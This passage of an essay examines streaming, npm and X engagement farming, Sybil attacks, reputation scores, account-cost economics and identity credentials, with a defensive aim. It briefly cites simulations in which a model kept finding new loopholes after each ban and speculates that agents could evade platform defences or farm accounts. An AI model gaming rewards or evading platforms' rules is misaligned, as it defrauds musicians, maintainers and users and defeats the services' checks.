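An account that plays 636 songs a day plays one every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. Smith's operation later grew to as many as 10,000 active accounts, which produced 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That is about 2.7 million a day, four times the 2017 figure. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a stream.

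Smith's main difficulty was that he had far too few songs. The services would notice if one obscure track suddenly had millions of plays, so he needed to spread the plays across a large catalogue. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, who told him in an email that "this is not 'music,' it's 'instant music'". The company agreed to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month and eventually provided hundreds of thousands.

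A billion streams spread over tens of thousands of songs would average at least 10,000 plays per song, not the couple that prosecutors describe. That many plays over several years is unremarkable for a real song, so the method could still defeat a check that looked at one track at a time.

It would also have defeated the cap suggested earlier, of ten counted plays per track per listener per day, since an account with thousands of songs never has to repeat one. A cap on each account's total paid plays would have worked better. At 100 a day, Smith's 1,040 accounts would have earned $520 a day instead of $3,307. But this cap would also reduce payments to musicians whose real fans leave music on all day.

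### Five years of warnings

Distributors and streaming services suspected Smith early. In March 2018 a distributor, a company that delivers musicians' tracks to streaming services, told him that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern of abuse. That October it said several services had reported him and it planned to remove his releases. A streaming service accused him in March 2019. Smith denied the accusations, demanded proof and continued. In March 2023 he promised another distributor not to engage in fraudulent streaming.

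The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that distributes some of the royalties due to US songwriters, stopped paying Smith that spring, five years after the first warning. One reason for the delay may be that an honest musician who had unknowingly hired a crooked promoter would have sent much the same denials. Acting faster on a suspicious pattern would have stopped Smith sooner, but it would also have deprived some innocent people of their income.

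Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million* reports that he also agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. The indictment had alleged more than $10 million.

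Prosecutors wanted a sentence closer to four years, as Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. Smith's lawyers argued for no prison time, partly on the ground that the scheme had not really affected any artists or songwriters. The money did come out of the pool that paid everyone else, but the loss to each of them was small. The $8 million was a little over $1 million a year, while Spotify alone paid out $11 billion in 2025, so a musician earning $10,000 a year would have lost about a dollar. With losses this small, no individual musician had much reason to investigate.

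Cooke calls this the first US conviction of a streaming fraudster, though Denmark had already prosecuted one. Industry groups told the court that people commit streaming fraud because they see little legal risk. Sentencing one person eight years after the first warning may not change that perception much.

The Department of Justice misleadingly calls the technology "super intelligence". A music generator made the songs, and Smith's accounts were "hard-coded" to play them, according to the indictment. No model decided what to play, when to play it or what to do when a service objected.

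### Fraudulent plays on Deezer

Song generators have become far easier to obtain since Smith needed a contract with a company. Deezer, a French streaming service that uses software to detect AI-made tracks, received about 20,000 of them a day in April 2025, or 18% of uploads, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Deezer was reporting 60,000 a day by January 2026 and 75,000 in April. In its latest figures, published in July, Deezer (2026) reported about 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on the busiest days in June.

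Fully AI-made tracks get between 1% and 3% of Deezer's streams, and Deezer classified up to 85% of those streams as fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. Deezer pays nothing for streams it classifies as fraudulent and leaves them out when it divides the royalties.

These figures also imply that most streaming fraud doesn't involve AI-made music. If AI tracks get 3% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, fraudulent AI streams are about 2.6% of all streams, or a third of the 8% that are fraudulent. At the lower end of Deezer's range, they are only about a tenth of the fraud. This comparison mixes 2026 listening with 2025 fraud rates, but the AI share of listening was probably no higher in 2025, so at least two-thirds of the fraudulent plays went to other tracks.

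The 85% figure is partly a result of Deezer's policy. Since 2025 it has kept AI-made tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which reduces real plays but has no effect on bots. If a group of AI tracks gets 85 fake plays and 15 real ones, and recommendations would have doubled the real plays, the fraudulent share would have been 74%. Deezer concludes that fraud is the main purpose of uploading these tracks, but bots playing a small number of tracks heavily could produce the same percentage even if most uploaders were hobbyists with no audience. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

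In July Deezer announced that it would remove AI-made tracks that people had used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months. The first rule forces fraudsters to replace their tracks, which now costs very little. The second mostly removes clutter, since tracks used for fraud have plenty of plays, and it will also remove some honest people's unpopular work. Refusing to pay for fake plays probably limits fraud more than either rule, because fraudsters can't avoid it by replacing their tracks.

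### How Tea rewarded empty packages

Code on npm comes in packages, which often need other packages, called *dependencies*, to work. Software that many packages depend on is probably useful, and its authors are often unpaid. Tea, also called tea.xyz, set out to reward them with cryptocurrency tokens. According to TechRadar's *Amazon researchers uncover major token farming malware scam*, a developer adds a small file that links a package to a digital wallet, and a higher impact score earns more tokens.

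This system is easy to exploit because authors choose their own packages' dependencies without anyone else's approval. Suppose, to simplify, that a package earns one point for each other package that depends on it. A programmer earns 50 points if 50 strangers each publish a package that depends on theirs. Someone who publishes 51 empty packages that all list one another as dependencies earns 51 × 50 = 2,550 points.

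A more careful formula would give more weight to dependents that are important themselves. PageRank, the method that Google first used to rank web pages, does this for links. Applied to packages, it could give each one a starting score of 0.15 and have it pass on 85% of its total score, split equally among its dependencies. A package that nobody depends on would score 0.15. If a farmer publishes 1,000 empty packages that all depend on one more, that last package scores

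0.15 + 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 127.65.

If it also depends on all 1,000 of them, the score it passes on comes back to it, and its total settles at 460. Circular dependencies more than triple the reward. Neither formula is Tea's own, but they show why a farmer would publish packages that depend on each other.

Publishing a new package takes almost no effort, and each one gets a starting score. A scheme could instead give starting scores only to packages that real projects are already known to use. A closed ring of packages would then score zero, because nothing outside the ring depends on anything inside it. A useful new package would also score zero until an established project adopted it.

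### The npm flood

In November 2025, Amazon's security researchers reported more than 150,000 packages published to farm Tea's tokens. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes packages with little or no original code, predictable names, links to wallets and circular dependencies. Researchers at Sonatype, a software security company, had found about 15,000 such packages in April 2024.

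A script was enough to publish the packages. *MAL-2025-67663* (2025), an entry for one of them in OSV, a public database of software security problems, describes programs that generate further packages under random names and publish them. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* calls this a worm, which usually means a program that spreads from one victim's computer to another. Some coverage, such as a summary by Briefly, describes the theft of tokens from unsuspecting developers. The AWS report fits farming better, since the researchers found no overtly malicious code and attribute the profit to inflated metrics.

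AWS sent its findings to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group that keeps a list of malicious packages. The foundation gave each package an identifier, on average within 30 minutes, so that security tools could block it. This protected programmers from installing the packages, but it didn't stop anyone from publishing more. The day after Amazon's announcement, a Sonatype executive put the total number of packages at 153,000, according to Briefly.

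A limit on new packages per account might have done more. SecurityWeek reports that an earlier investigation had traced about 80,000 packages to 18 accounts, or roughly 4,400 each. With a limit of ten new packages a day, those accounts would have needed more than 14 months to publish them. Few honest developers publish that many a day, and npm could exempt the large projects that do. The farmers could have opened more accounts, but they would have needed hundreds to publish at the same rate.

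AWS doesn't report any payouts, so it's unclear how much the farmers earned. npm had to store and serve the packages, and programmers had to search through them for something useful. npm couldn't correct the formula that caused the flood of packages, because the formula belonged to Tea. Moltbook likewise couldn't correct the incentive when outside developers rewarded agents for posts that minted tokens.

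Detection can also harm honest participants, because anyone who legitimately joined Tea has the same wallet file in their packages. The file alone can't identify a farmer. The AWS researchers also looked for cloned code, circular dependencies and other signs.

### Who pays for posts on X

People can earn money from posting on X in at least three ways. One is through X, which shares revenue with some accounts. To qualify, according to X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*, an account needs a paid subscription, at least 500 verified followers and 5 million unpaid views in three months, or about 55,000 a day. Earnings then depend partly on how often verified users see the account's posts in their home feeds, so views by unverified bots shouldn't raise that part of the earnings.

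The second route was InfoFi (short for "information finance"), a group of cryptocurrency apps that gave people tokens or other perks for posting about particular projects. The third is advertising, where a company privately pays the owner of a popular account to promote its product.

X closed the second route on 15 January 2026 by withdrawing the apps' access to its programming interface, as The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) reports. An app that pays for posts has to find and count them, which is hard to do at scale without that access. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced the change. He blamed the apps for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam" and expected an improvement "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore".

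Kaito, the best known of the apps, said it would end its Yaps programme after discussions with X, and its token fell 20%, according to Protos' *Nikita Bier causes collapse of crypto InfoFi*. Shahid (2026) reports in *X API Ban Kills Kaito and InfoFi Crypto Projects* that another app, Cookie, ended its own scheme. Anyone who had earned tokens with honest posts lost that income too. The effect on spam is much less certain than the effect on the apps, because X published no figures comparing the weeks before and after the ban.

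Some of the spam that month came from a rumour among cryptocurrency users that replying to hundreds of posts a day would increase their reach. Bier said the ranking system didn't work that way, according to Social Media Today. X then penalised very short posts, which also affected people who were just saying "GM" (good morning), a common greeting in that community, and it soon reversed the penalty. Keeping a formula partly secret can make it harder to exploit, but here the uncertainty also led people to post mass replies that, according to X, didn't increase their reach.

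### Bans, chatbots and copied posts

After January, X focused more on the accounts. In February, Bier warned that X might suspend any account that wasn't operated by hand, and told developers to run bots through the official interface. X later tightened its rules on automated replies through that interface too, according to PiunikaWeb.

In April, users noticed follower counts dropping and familiar accounts disappearing. *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) reports that Bier said X was suspending 208 bots a minute. That would be about 300,000 a day if the rate continued, but X is the only source for the figure.

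Bier announced in July that a campaign had removed 42,000 X accounts that were "automating replies using chatbots". At April's rate, X would have suspended that many in less than three and a half hours. The July accounts may have been harder to find, since a chatbot's reply can fit the post it answers. Neither figure shows how much spam was left. A rise in suspensions could mean that X had become better at catching bots or that there were more bots, and the owner of a suspended account can often open another.

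Bier said most of the July accounts posted "thought-leadership slop about artificial intelligence" to build an audience and attract paid promotions from AI companies. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* quotes his posts at length. If he was right about the motive, these farmers were using the third route. X can't close that route by withdrawing an app's access and can only remove the accounts that advertisers would pay for.

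According to Bier, one spammer had changed method 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. He said X now needed 12 to 18 hours to respond. If X had responded that quickly throughout, the spammer's methods would have worked for a total of 20 to 30 days in those six months, which was evidently enough to make it worth trying again.

X's detection also flagged at least one account by mistake. Its owner wrote that X had labelled it as spam and reinstated it about 12 hours after he asked for a review. The number of similar cases is unknown.

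On 16 July X said it would remove accounts from revenue sharing if they asked for engagement three or more times, for instance by promising to follow everyone who replied. It also changed its payment rules so that when an account reposts somebody else's video with a new introduction or watermark, the views that earn money count for the original uploader. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Bier's claim that X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in that cycle, another number that only X can check.

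Redirecting the money seems to me the best of these measures. X doesn't have to decide whether a person or a program copied the post, and the payment goes to the original poster, who lost out. But X must identify the original correctly, or it will pay the wrong person. Redirecting also doesn't affect what an advertiser pays the copier privately.

### What a reasoning agent adds

Scripts were enough to play Smith's songs and publish the npm packages. A reasoning agent would have made both operations more expensive without raising the count any faster. A play counts the same whether a model or a timer starts it. If each of Smith's streams had required a model call costing a tenth of a cent, the calls would have used up a fifth of the half-cent he expected to earn per stream.

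Language models are more useful when somebody looks at the content. The npm packages had predictable names and copied code, so Amazon's researchers could write rules to find them. Replies on X have to pass for conversation, and a model can write a different one for every post. It could also reword a popular joke, which would make it harder to match to the original than a copy.

But varied content doesn't require an agent. Smith's supplier generated hundreds of thousands of different songs for accounts that followed a fixed program. The chatbots on X may have worked similarly, with a script choosing the posts and a model writing only the replies. Bier said they had no "human in the loop", but that doesn't establish how much the model decided. The chatbots' owners had presumably set the aim of attracting advertisers, so the campaign isn't evidence that agents farm engagement without being told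 to.

An agent could also adapt when a service changes its rules, though people seem to have done this in these cases. Smith looked for more songs when the services began watching for fraud, and Bier described the spammer with 40 methods as a person he might as well hire. An agent could plausibly take over some of that work, since the model in Liu and colleagues' simulations kept finding new loopholes after each ban. If an agent could find a new method in minutes instead of several days, a response time of 12 to 18 hours would be too slow.

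How much adaptation helps depends on the defence. If a filter looks for certain words or patterns, the agent can change them. But if a service pays for at most 100 plays per account per day, better wording makes no difference, and the farmer needs more accounts.

Some stronger defences would favour agents over scripts. If Tea counted only dependencies from established projects, a ring of empty packages would earn nothing, and a farmer would have to persuade a real maintainer to adopt a package. A script can't do that, but an agent could write a working package, offer it to projects and answer the maintainers' questions, much as agents already do to get pull requests merged on GitHub. Tea would get what it wanted to pay for if the package was useful, but maintainers would have to spend time identifying well-presented packages that were barely useful.

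An agent that can use a web browser could also do much of the work of opening accounts, for less money than people would charge. Prosecutors describe opening thousands of streaming accounts as labour-intensive, and Smith paid people in the US and abroad to fill in the forms. Each account would still need a paid subscription. Smith put more than $1.3 million of his royalties into the cards he used to pay for his subscriptions.

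## Identity checks and the cost of running many accounts

The strength of a per-account limit depends on the price of opening another account. Michael Smith needed a paid subscription for each additional account, while anyone could register agents on Moltbook for free. Computer scientists and economists had worked out much of the theory of cheap accounts by 2005, long before language models could run them.

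### Why a service can't count people by itself

The basic result comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which studied peer-to-peer networks, where computers store files or do work for one another without a central owner. A computer in such a network receives only messages from the others. It can try to find out whether two accounts have different owners by asking a trusted authority, running its own test, or relying on other accounts to vouch for them. Douceur proved that tests and vouching fail under realistic conditions.

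A test can require resources, such as the computing power to solve a hard puzzle within a minute. Someone with 500 times the computing power of the weakest participant can still pass as 500 participants, and even that limit holds only if every account takes the test at the same time. If accounts can take it one after another, one cheap computer can pass it for any number of them.

Vouching has a similar weakness. If the network accepts any account that ten existing accounts vouch for, an attacker who gets ten accounts accepted can use them to admit as many more as they like. If the honest members also run their tests at different times, an attacker with one weak computer can present a new identity to each group of ten, creating 100 identities in a network of 1,000 honest members.

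To stop one participant from running many accounts, a network without an authority to verify identities would need members with nearly equal resources. It would also have to test every account at the same time and have more members vouching for each newcomer than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic at large scale.

A forum or music service has a central owner, which makes it easier to coordinate tests. But the owner still sees only accounts, so it usually relies on a check by someone else, such as a phone company or another website. Douceur warned that this protection can disappear when the other party changes something for its own reasons. His example was a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses. A proposed privacy feature would have made those addresses much easier to change.

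*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for making sure that an authority issues only one identity per person. In practice, somebody has to check manually or in person, which is slow and expensive. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen credentials.

### Reputation scores that resist extra accounts

A service could accept that fake accounts exist and look for a reputation score that those accounts can't inflate. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no *symmetric* score has this property. Traupman explains that a score is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves their reputations unchanged. Such a score depends only on who rates whom, with no special treatment for any account.

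If an attacker copies the entire network using fake accounts that rate one another exactly as the real ones do, the copy of the most respected account has the same ratings around it as the original. A symmetric formula must therefore give both the same score. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), gives a stronger theorem that no symmetric score is safe even if an attacker can add only one account.

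In the earlier example, a ring of empty npm packages could raise its own score because PageRank is symmetric. The remedy suggested there, tying starting scores to real projects, makes the formula asymmetric.

Asymmetric scores start from an account the service already trusts and follow ratings outward. One of them, *max-flow*, gives each rating a capacity, like a pipe, and scores an account by how much could flow to it from the trusted account. An attacker can't increase the flow by adding fake accounts, because everything that reaches them must pass through ratings from honest users.

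The attacker may still overtake a rival. Suppose the trusted account gives Ann a rating of 3 and Bob a rating of 2, and Ann gives Bob a rating of 2. Under max-flow, Ann's score is 3 and Bob's is 4, because he receives 2 directly and 2 through Ann. If Ann moves her rating of Bob to a second account that nobody trusts, his score falls to 2 and she ranks above him. Loiseau therefore lists max-flow as safe against inflated scores but not against changes in rank. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, describe it as safe against both, but this example supports Loiseau. PathRank, an alternative, uses only the best single path to each account. Anyone whose best path runs through Ann already ranks below her, so she gains nothing by cutting it, and Loiseau lists PathRank as safe against both.

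These guarantees cover each account's score or rank separately, but a farmer may care about the total. Suppose an honest user gives the attacker a rating of 10, and the attacker gives a rating of 10 to each of 1,000 fake accounts. Under max-flow, each fake account scores 10. None of them outranks the attacker, but if the service pays a dollar to each account that scores 10, the fake accounts earn the attacker $1,000 from one honest rating. Stannat and colleagues show that under max-flow the attacker's total gain can grow without limit relative to the honest work behind it.

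### Why newcomers have to earn trust

People can also use accounts one after another and leave a bad reputation behind each time. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this as a game in which randomly matched pairs either cooperate or cheat. If both players cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. In every round, some players leave and the same number arrive. Everyone can see what their partner has done under the partner's current name.

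If nobody can change names, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. If new names are free, a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. The players could deter this by agreeing to stop cooperating permanently once anybody cheats, but then one person pressing the wrong key would end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier solution makes newcomers "pay their dues". They cooperate with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. Starting again then costs enough that established players would rather keep their good names. If a share α of the players leaves each round, the average payoff per round is about

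1 − α/(2 − α).

If 10% of players leave each round (α = 0.1), players stay for ten rounds on average and get about 0.95 a round instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better when the population is large, mistakes are rare but do happen, and fewer than 30% of players leave each round. Under those conditions, some mistreatment of honest newcomers is unavoidable if players can get new names for free.

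Moltbook's first-day caps and GitHub's exemptions for older accounts are dues of this kind. But waiting periods work poorly against farmers. Someone with 1,000 accounts can age them all in the time it takes to age one, so the wait burdens a farmer hardly more than an honest newcomer. Dues that take up a person's attention, such as a conversation with a maintainer, are much harder to repeat 1,000 times, at least until an agent can hold that conversation convincingly.

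An entry fee avoids mistreating newcomers, but it can exclude poorer people. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and a dollar matters 100 times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. A fee large enough to cancel the 1 unit a wealthy player gains by cheating once would be worth about 100 units to a poor player, who expects only about 10 units from the whole game and would never pay it.

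### When farming pays

The price of an account matters only in relation to what the account can earn. Suppose an account costs *c*, can take *r* rewarded actions a day worth *v* each, and lasts *L* days before the service removes it. Farming pays when

*r* × *v* × *L* > *c*.

An account that takes 20 actions a day and earns a tenth of a cent per action makes $0.60 in 30 days. Farming is profitable if an account costs $0.10, but not if it costs $5.

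The relevant cost is that of the cheapest way to get a working account, whether the farmer creates, buys, rents or steals it. If each action needs a call to a language model, the price of the call must be subtracted from *v*. At $0.0004 a call, the same account would earn $0.36.

The next table gives the profit per account with and without a daily cap. Without the cap, each account acts every 20 seconds, or 4,320 times a day.

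| | Account costs $0.10 | Account costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $129.50 | $124.60 |
| Cap of 20 actions a day | $0.50 | −$4.40 |

Farming becomes unprofitable only when a cap on each account is combined with a price for opening one. If accounts are nearly free, a cap mainly encourages people to open more of them. A farmer who was making $129.50 from one account can make the same from 259 capped ones. With a $5 price and no cap, the farmer recovers the price in just over a day and has an incentive to work the account harder.

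The combination also lets a service set a higher cap on daily actions, which restricts honest users less. At $5 an account, farming breaks even at about 167 actions a day, so a cap of 100 would still make it unprofitable, and few honest users would reach that cap.

A one-off charge stops deterring account farming if accounts last long enough. A $5 account that earns two cents a day recovers its price after 250 days, so the service still has to find and remove farmed accounts. If the charge were $5 every month, the same account would lose money however long it survived, because it earns only about $0.60 a month.

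A cap on paid plays makes fake streaming unprofitable if it keeps each account's earnings below its subscription price. The cap suggested earlier, 100 paid plays per account per day, would have let each of Smith's accounts earn about $15 a month at the half-cent he expected per play. If a subscription cost $10 a month, he would still have made money. A cap of 60 would have held each account to about $9 a month, less than the subscription cost.

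The formula assumes that each action earns a little by itself, but often the reward comes only when many accounts act together, as when 500 votes put a post on a front page. If that position is worth $200 to an advertiser, buying 500 accounts at $0.10 each costs $50 and makes a profit on the first use. At $5 each, the accounts cost $2,500, and the advertiser would have to reuse them many times to break even. Almost every forum caps votes at one per account per post, but this doesn't stop the advertiser if accounts are cheap.

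### What Moltbook's X accounts show

When a person claimed an agent, Moltbook tied it to an account on X. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X handles in the agents' profiles, and all but eight controlled exactly one agent. They conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms and consisted of 106,916 independent pairs of one human and one agent.

That conclusion is compatible with Wiz's finding of about 88 agents per owner, because Wiz divided all registered agents by the number of owners, and most registered agents did nothing. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) reports about 1.6 million registered agents, of which only 20,894 had posted when the researchers collected their data. Of those, 17,745 had a linked X handle, close to the roughly 17,000 owners in Wiz's database. The simplest explanation is that a typical owner had about one working agent, and that scripts registered most of the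 others without anybody claiming them, since the link to a human appears to have been optional.

Wiz found far fewer owners than agents on Moltbook. This conflicts with another explanation, given in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, that Moltbook automatically created an agent for each owner who registered and that many owners never activated theirs. Under that explanation, there would be about as many owners as agents.

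Finding one handle per agent doesn't show that a different person ran each agent. If each agent needs its own handle, someone who wants 100 agents has to bring 100 handles, and the data will look the same as if 100 independent people had each brought one. Other evidence suggests that some people ran several agents. The comment farm's four accounts probably had a single operator, and Li found 6,823 agents in groups whose names suggested that they were created in batches.

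Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 98.8% of the X profiles had the default picture, 71.1% had neither a picture nor a biography, and the median account had no followers. Profiles like these could come from farmers who open or buy accounts in bulk, or from real people who had never used X and joined only to claim an agent.

The figures may also be wrong. Li examined 18,651 owners' X accounts and found that 69.1%, or about 12,900, had at least one follower. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* retrieved 17,739 profiles directly from X and found posts on 15,552 of them. Yet if 98.8% of the handles in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had the default picture, fewer than 1,300 had chosen their own. It would be strange for so many people to post and attract followers on X without adding a picture. Many of the blank fields could be missing data that the analysis treated as zeros and default pictures.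 The owners may also have changed, since the samples come from different periods and the later one includes the rush of token minters.

Shared payment details would be better evidence of common ownership than profile pictures. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 different Ethereum wallet addresses on Moltbook. If hundreds of agents with separate handles sent their tokens to one wallet, they would very likely belong to one person or group. A careful operator could use a separate wallet for each agent, but would eventually have to combine the money to spend it.

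A check at sign-up also goes out of date. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) looked up the X handles of 1,494 agents' owners in August 2026. Of these, 1,281 (86%) still had a live account, and the other 213 had been renamed, deleted or suspended. The researchers had no way to contact the owners of 256 agents. They had selected these agents for a survey, so the share of live accounts may differ for Moltbook as a whole.

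Rechecking owners' X accounts would have been cheap. The researchers paid X one cent per profile, about $15 in total, and at that price Moltbook could have rechecked all 176,572 agents with a handle in the researchers' wider data for less than $1,800. It could then have paused any agent whose owner's account had disappeared. This would have shortened the life of farmed accounts that X caught, but it would also have punished people who had left X or changed their name there.

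### Digg, Reddit and checks for humans

Digg, which ranked links by its users' votes, closed in 2026 because of bots. That year, Reddit, a much larger site that also depends on votes, began asking suspicious accounts to show that a human was running them.

Young sites are especially easy to manipulate. If 50 honest votes are enough to top the front page, someone with 100 accounts at $0.10 each can control it for $10. On a site where the top post gets 5,000 votes, the same control would cost at least $500. A young site can't rely on reputation either, because all its accounts are new and nobody has had time to build one. According to *The Internet Is Over* (Matthew, 2026), bots destroyed one new platform in 60 days.

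Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest users an identity check. Suppose a site has a million accounts, of which farmers run 50,000, and its detector flags 60% of the farmed accounts and 1% of the honest ones. The site then checks 30,000 farmed accounts and 9,500 honest ones, instead of all 950,000 honest ones. But 20,000 farmed accounts go unchecked, and nearly a quarter of the accounts it checks belong to honest people.

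Such a check mainly shortens the life of farmed accounts, because a farmer can abandon any account that the site challenges. The capped account described earlier costs $0.10 and earns $0.60 in a month. If the site challenges 60% of these accounts halfway through the month and the farmer abandons them, average earnings fall to $0.42, so farming is still profitable. If each account costs $0.50, however, the check turns a $0.10 profit per account into a $0.08 loss. Selective checks therefore work best when accounts already cost something.

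Account farmers will also adapt to the detector, so the accounts that avoid a challenge will increasingly be the ones that imitate people well.

Checking that an account has a human behind it is also weaker than checking that each account has a different human behind it. Unlocking a phone with a fingerprint shows that a person was there at that moment, but the same person could do it again for 100 accounts, one after another. Douceur identified this weakness in tests that don't happen simultaneously. Each account takes the farmer a little human time, but there is no fixed limit on how many accounts one person can approve.

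### Proof of personhood

*Proof of personhood* supplies that limit. It is a credential showing that an account belongs to a distinct human, without necessarily showing which one. Friedman and Resnick had already described how to build something similar in 2001, and called the result a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted issuer gives each person at most one for each "arena", such as a site or a group of related forums. The method uses a pair of linked cryptographic keys, a private one for signing and a public one that lets others verify the signature:

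1. The person creates a new pair of keys for the arena. The public key will serve as a pseudonym.
2. The person disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, and sends it to the issuer in a request signed with their real identity.
3. The issuer checks that this person has never had a certificate for the arena, then signs the disguised key without learning what it is.
4. The person removes the random number. The issuer's signature remains valid on the original public key.
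5. The site verifies the signature. It now knows that the account's owner has only one certificate there, but not the owner's name.

Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never reads. The issuer knows who has a certificate but not which account it belongs to.

The cryptography doesn't check that each applicant is a different person. Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at MIT, proposed doing this at "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings where each person could get one online persona. If every party took place at the same time, nobody could attend two. This would meet Douceur's requirement that everyone be tested simultaneously on a resource they have in nearly equal amounts, since each person has one body. Simultaneous parties would be awkward to organise for a service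 with users in every time zone.

A site could still admit people without a credential. In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, players can still use ordinary pseudonyms, but other players distrust them. A forum could similarly let anyone post but count only votes from credentialed accounts in its rankings. Fake accounts could still fill the site with posts, but they couldn't raise one another's posts in the rankings.

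### Credentials for agents

Proof of personhood is little use to an agent that openly works for somebody. An *agent credential* would identify the agent and whoever is responsible for it. Each agent could have its own key and sign everything it sends to a service. Douceur notes that a key makes an identity persistent and hard to forge, so a service could recognise an agent when it returns. But a key doesn't show that two agents have different owners, since one person can create a million keys, so the credential also needs a certificate from someone who has checked who owns the agent.

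Moltbook's link to X was a basic version of this. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* describes the X handle as the only public connection between an agent and a person. A stronger version could use the same kind of blind signature as above to give a service a stable code for each owner. All of one person's agents would share that code without revealing the person's name.

The service could then apply its limits to each owner, so that someone with 50 agents and a limit of 20 posts a day would have to divide those 20 posts among the agents. GitHub already does something similar by counting an agent's pull requests towards its user's cap, though a user can get round this with a second account. The service could also penalise the owner. *When Agents Talk* raises the possibility that an operator has written spam or manipulation into an agent's configuration files. In that case, banning only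 the agent would leave the operator free to configure another.

Catalini and colleagues expect cryptographic provenance, a verifiable record of where something came from, to become more valuable as machine output gets cheaper. Such a record would help a service decide whom to hold responsible for a pull request, but it wouldn't show whether the code was good.

If identified agents face limits and unidentified accounts don't, account farmers will leave off the agent credential and pose as people. Platforms therefore also need some way to verify humans, so that they can give less reach or lower limits to accounts verified as neither human nor agent. They also need to give honest agent owners a reason to use the credential, such as higher limits or API access.

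### Objections and replies

Many people have good reasons to avoid linking an account to their identity. Friedman and Resnick mention whistle-blowers, political dissidents and people in support groups for stigmatised illnesses. Blind signatures protect much of this privacy, because the site doesn't need a person's name and the issuer isn't told which account the certificate is for. But an issuer that sees someone collect a certificate at noon and a new account appear at five past can still guess that the account is theirs. Friedman and Resnick suggest waiting a random time before using the certificate, but on a small site with two new members a week, even a long wait may do little to hide the link. Sites that collect identity documents directly create a greater risk, since a leak like Moltbook's would expose passports and faces as well as handles.

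Identity checks also exclude people who lack the right document, device or money. A refundable deposit would be fairer than a fee, because an honest person eventually gets it back. Friedman and Resnick mention deposits but prefer fees where nobody trusts a central authority to decide who forfeits a deposit. Commercial platforms already make similar decisions when they ban accounts. But someone without $5 to spare can't pay a deposit either, so a site would need another way in, such as a low-limit account that lets the user earn trust slowly.

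Someone limited to one identifier for life could be locked out permanently if they lose its key, but making replacements easy to get would lead account farmers to report false losses to collect more identifiers. The issuer therefore has to cancel the old identifier whenever it grants a new one. To do that, it needs some way to recognise the old identifier, which gives up part of the privacy that blind signatures provide.

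Farmers can also rent other people's credentials. Identity checks can still deter them, because the rent adds to the cost of each account in the break-even formula. In the earlier example, a capped account earns $0.60 a month, so a rent of $2 would make farming unprofitable. The owner also risks a lifetime ban, which should push the rent up, though the ban matters little to someone who never planned to use the site. But one person's credential may open accounts on many sites. With capped accounts on 50 sites, it could bring in $30 a month, enough to pay a rent of $10 and leave a profit. A single identifier for all 50 sites would let them share bans, making renting riskier, but it would also let them combine everything they know about each person.

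A verified person can still hand their account to an agent. How much this matters depends on what the service uses the metric for. If a forum wants each person to have equal influence, an agent that casts its owner's single vote does little damage, however it decides. But on a music service, a real subscriber whose agent plays songs all night would pass every identity check and still divert money from other musicians. The service would also need to cap paid plays or require some evidence that the subscriber was listening.

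Identity checks also don't stop low-quality work from many real people. The flagged pull requests at click came from 256 accounts, and the data can't rule out that each belonged to a different person. If so, even perfect proof of personhood would have let all of them in.
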